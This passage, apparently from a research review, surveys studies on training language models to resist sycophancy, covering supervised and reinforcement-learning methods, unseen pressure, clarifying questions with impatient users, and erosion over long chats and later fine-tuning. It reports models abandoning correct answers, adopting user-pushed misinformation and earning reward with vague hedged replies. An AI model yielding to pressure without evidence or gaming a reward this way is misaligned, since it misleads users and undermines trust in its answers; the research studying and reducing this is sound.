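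More recent work has found the same problem with SFT. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models trained on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted only 27% to 47% of correct suggestions on questions they had got wrong. Models trained with the paper's reinforcement-learning method accepted 65% to 80%. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that a good method must make models yield less often without evidence, while still letting them change their answers when the evidence justifies it.

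Balanced data don't necessarily teach a model to weigh evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the trained 8B model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. Relying on those probabilities works for trivia, where the model has often seen the right answer before. But a model can't know from its training whether a particular laptop shuts down on mains power, so the training data also need examples of users reporting new facts.

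### Does resistance carry over to new kinds of pressure?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested their models on pressure that the training hadn't included. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. After balanced training, it stayed at 73%. In a separate test, a user argued for misinformation over several rounds. The model adopted the false claim on 61% of questions before the training and 23% after it.

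Mohsin and colleagues went further in separating pressure from evidence. For each question, they wrote two passages that supported opposite answers and combined each passage with three levels of claimed authority. The user always pushed the same opinion, so the evidence contradicted it in half the cases. After SFT, they used GRPO with a reward that favoured replies close to what the model would have said about the same passage without pressure. A model could not earn this reward by sticking to one answer, because the right answer changed with the passage.

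They tested five models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, a form of pressure that training hadn't included. Sycophancy fell by about 16 percentage points in each model, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama 3.1-8B. The models still went along with the user more than half the time. Other forms of sycophancy, such as accepting a misleading framing of the question, did not decrease.

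This reward penalised hedging words to stop the model from earning a good score with vague replies. That penalty would be harmful when a user demands a verdict, because a best guess labelled as a guess contains such words, and penalising them would push the model towards a flat verdict. A developer who borrows this method should penalise hedging only when it doesn't fit the evidence.

### Users who stop answering

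No published study seems to have trained a model to seek evidence and then tested it on users who demand a verdict. In the closest study, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from image-generation requests. They removed between 1 and 15 details from a full description and rewarded the model for the share it recovered.

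One version trained with patient simulated users, who answered every question, and the other with impatient ones, who could stop at any point and ask for the result. The table shows the share of missing details each version recovered when it was allowed one question per missing detail.

| Version | Patient users | Impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with patient users | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 76.4% | 65.9% |

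The untrained model recovered only 27.7% with patient users, so training helped a great deal. But training with impatient users brought no advantage, even when the test users were impatient. This suggests that simulating impatient users is not enough to teach a model to ask its most valuable question first. However, the gap between the two versions is small, and the test had only 78 images.

The version trained with patient simulated users also did well with real people. In 456 sessions with 76 participants, who could stop answering at any time, it matched a target image more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. Behaviour learned from cooperative users can therefore persist under some ordinary impatience. But the participants didn't argue or demand certainty, and the reward didn't depend on whether the model flagged what it was still guessing.

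### Long conversations and later fine-tuning

Even a model that resists well can give in eventually. In *SPINE*, every model tested abandoned its position in a larger share of conversations as the number of turns grew. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates among the commercial models. Basta and colleagues found that models were most likely to concede at the first challenge, but the two results are compatible because even a small chance of conceding at each later turn adds up. A model with a 2% chance of giving in at each turn will have done so in about a third of conversations after 20 turns. Training dialogues with only one or two pressure turns therefore don't cover most of a long conversation.

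Models that resisted better in *SPINE* were also more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving in. This is another reason to train on dialogues in which the assistant withdraws an overclaim, with the overclaim masked. But *SPINE* tested released models, so it can't show how long a specially trained habit would last.

Later fine-tuning can also erode the habit. *SEAT* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on new, invented facts and found that the model then answered assertively where it had previously admitted it didn't know. Changing only a small part of the weights, together with other safeguards, preserved more of the model's original caution. Admitting ignorance is only one part of evidence-seeking, but there is no obvious reason why a habit of asking questions would survive fine-tuning better.

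General preference data may do similar damage even when it looks harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on preference data from pairs of teacher models. The more sycophantic one teacher was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to become, although no example contained explicit sycophantic agreement. Filtering out suspicious examples didn't solve the problem unless it removed a large part of the data.

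The paper did not start from a model trained to resist pressure, so we can only infer that such data would undo that resistance. That possibility is still a good reason to test the teacher models for sycophancy before using their replies, and to repeat the insistence test after every later round of training. Mixing some of the pressure dialogues into that later training might also help, but none of these studies tried it.
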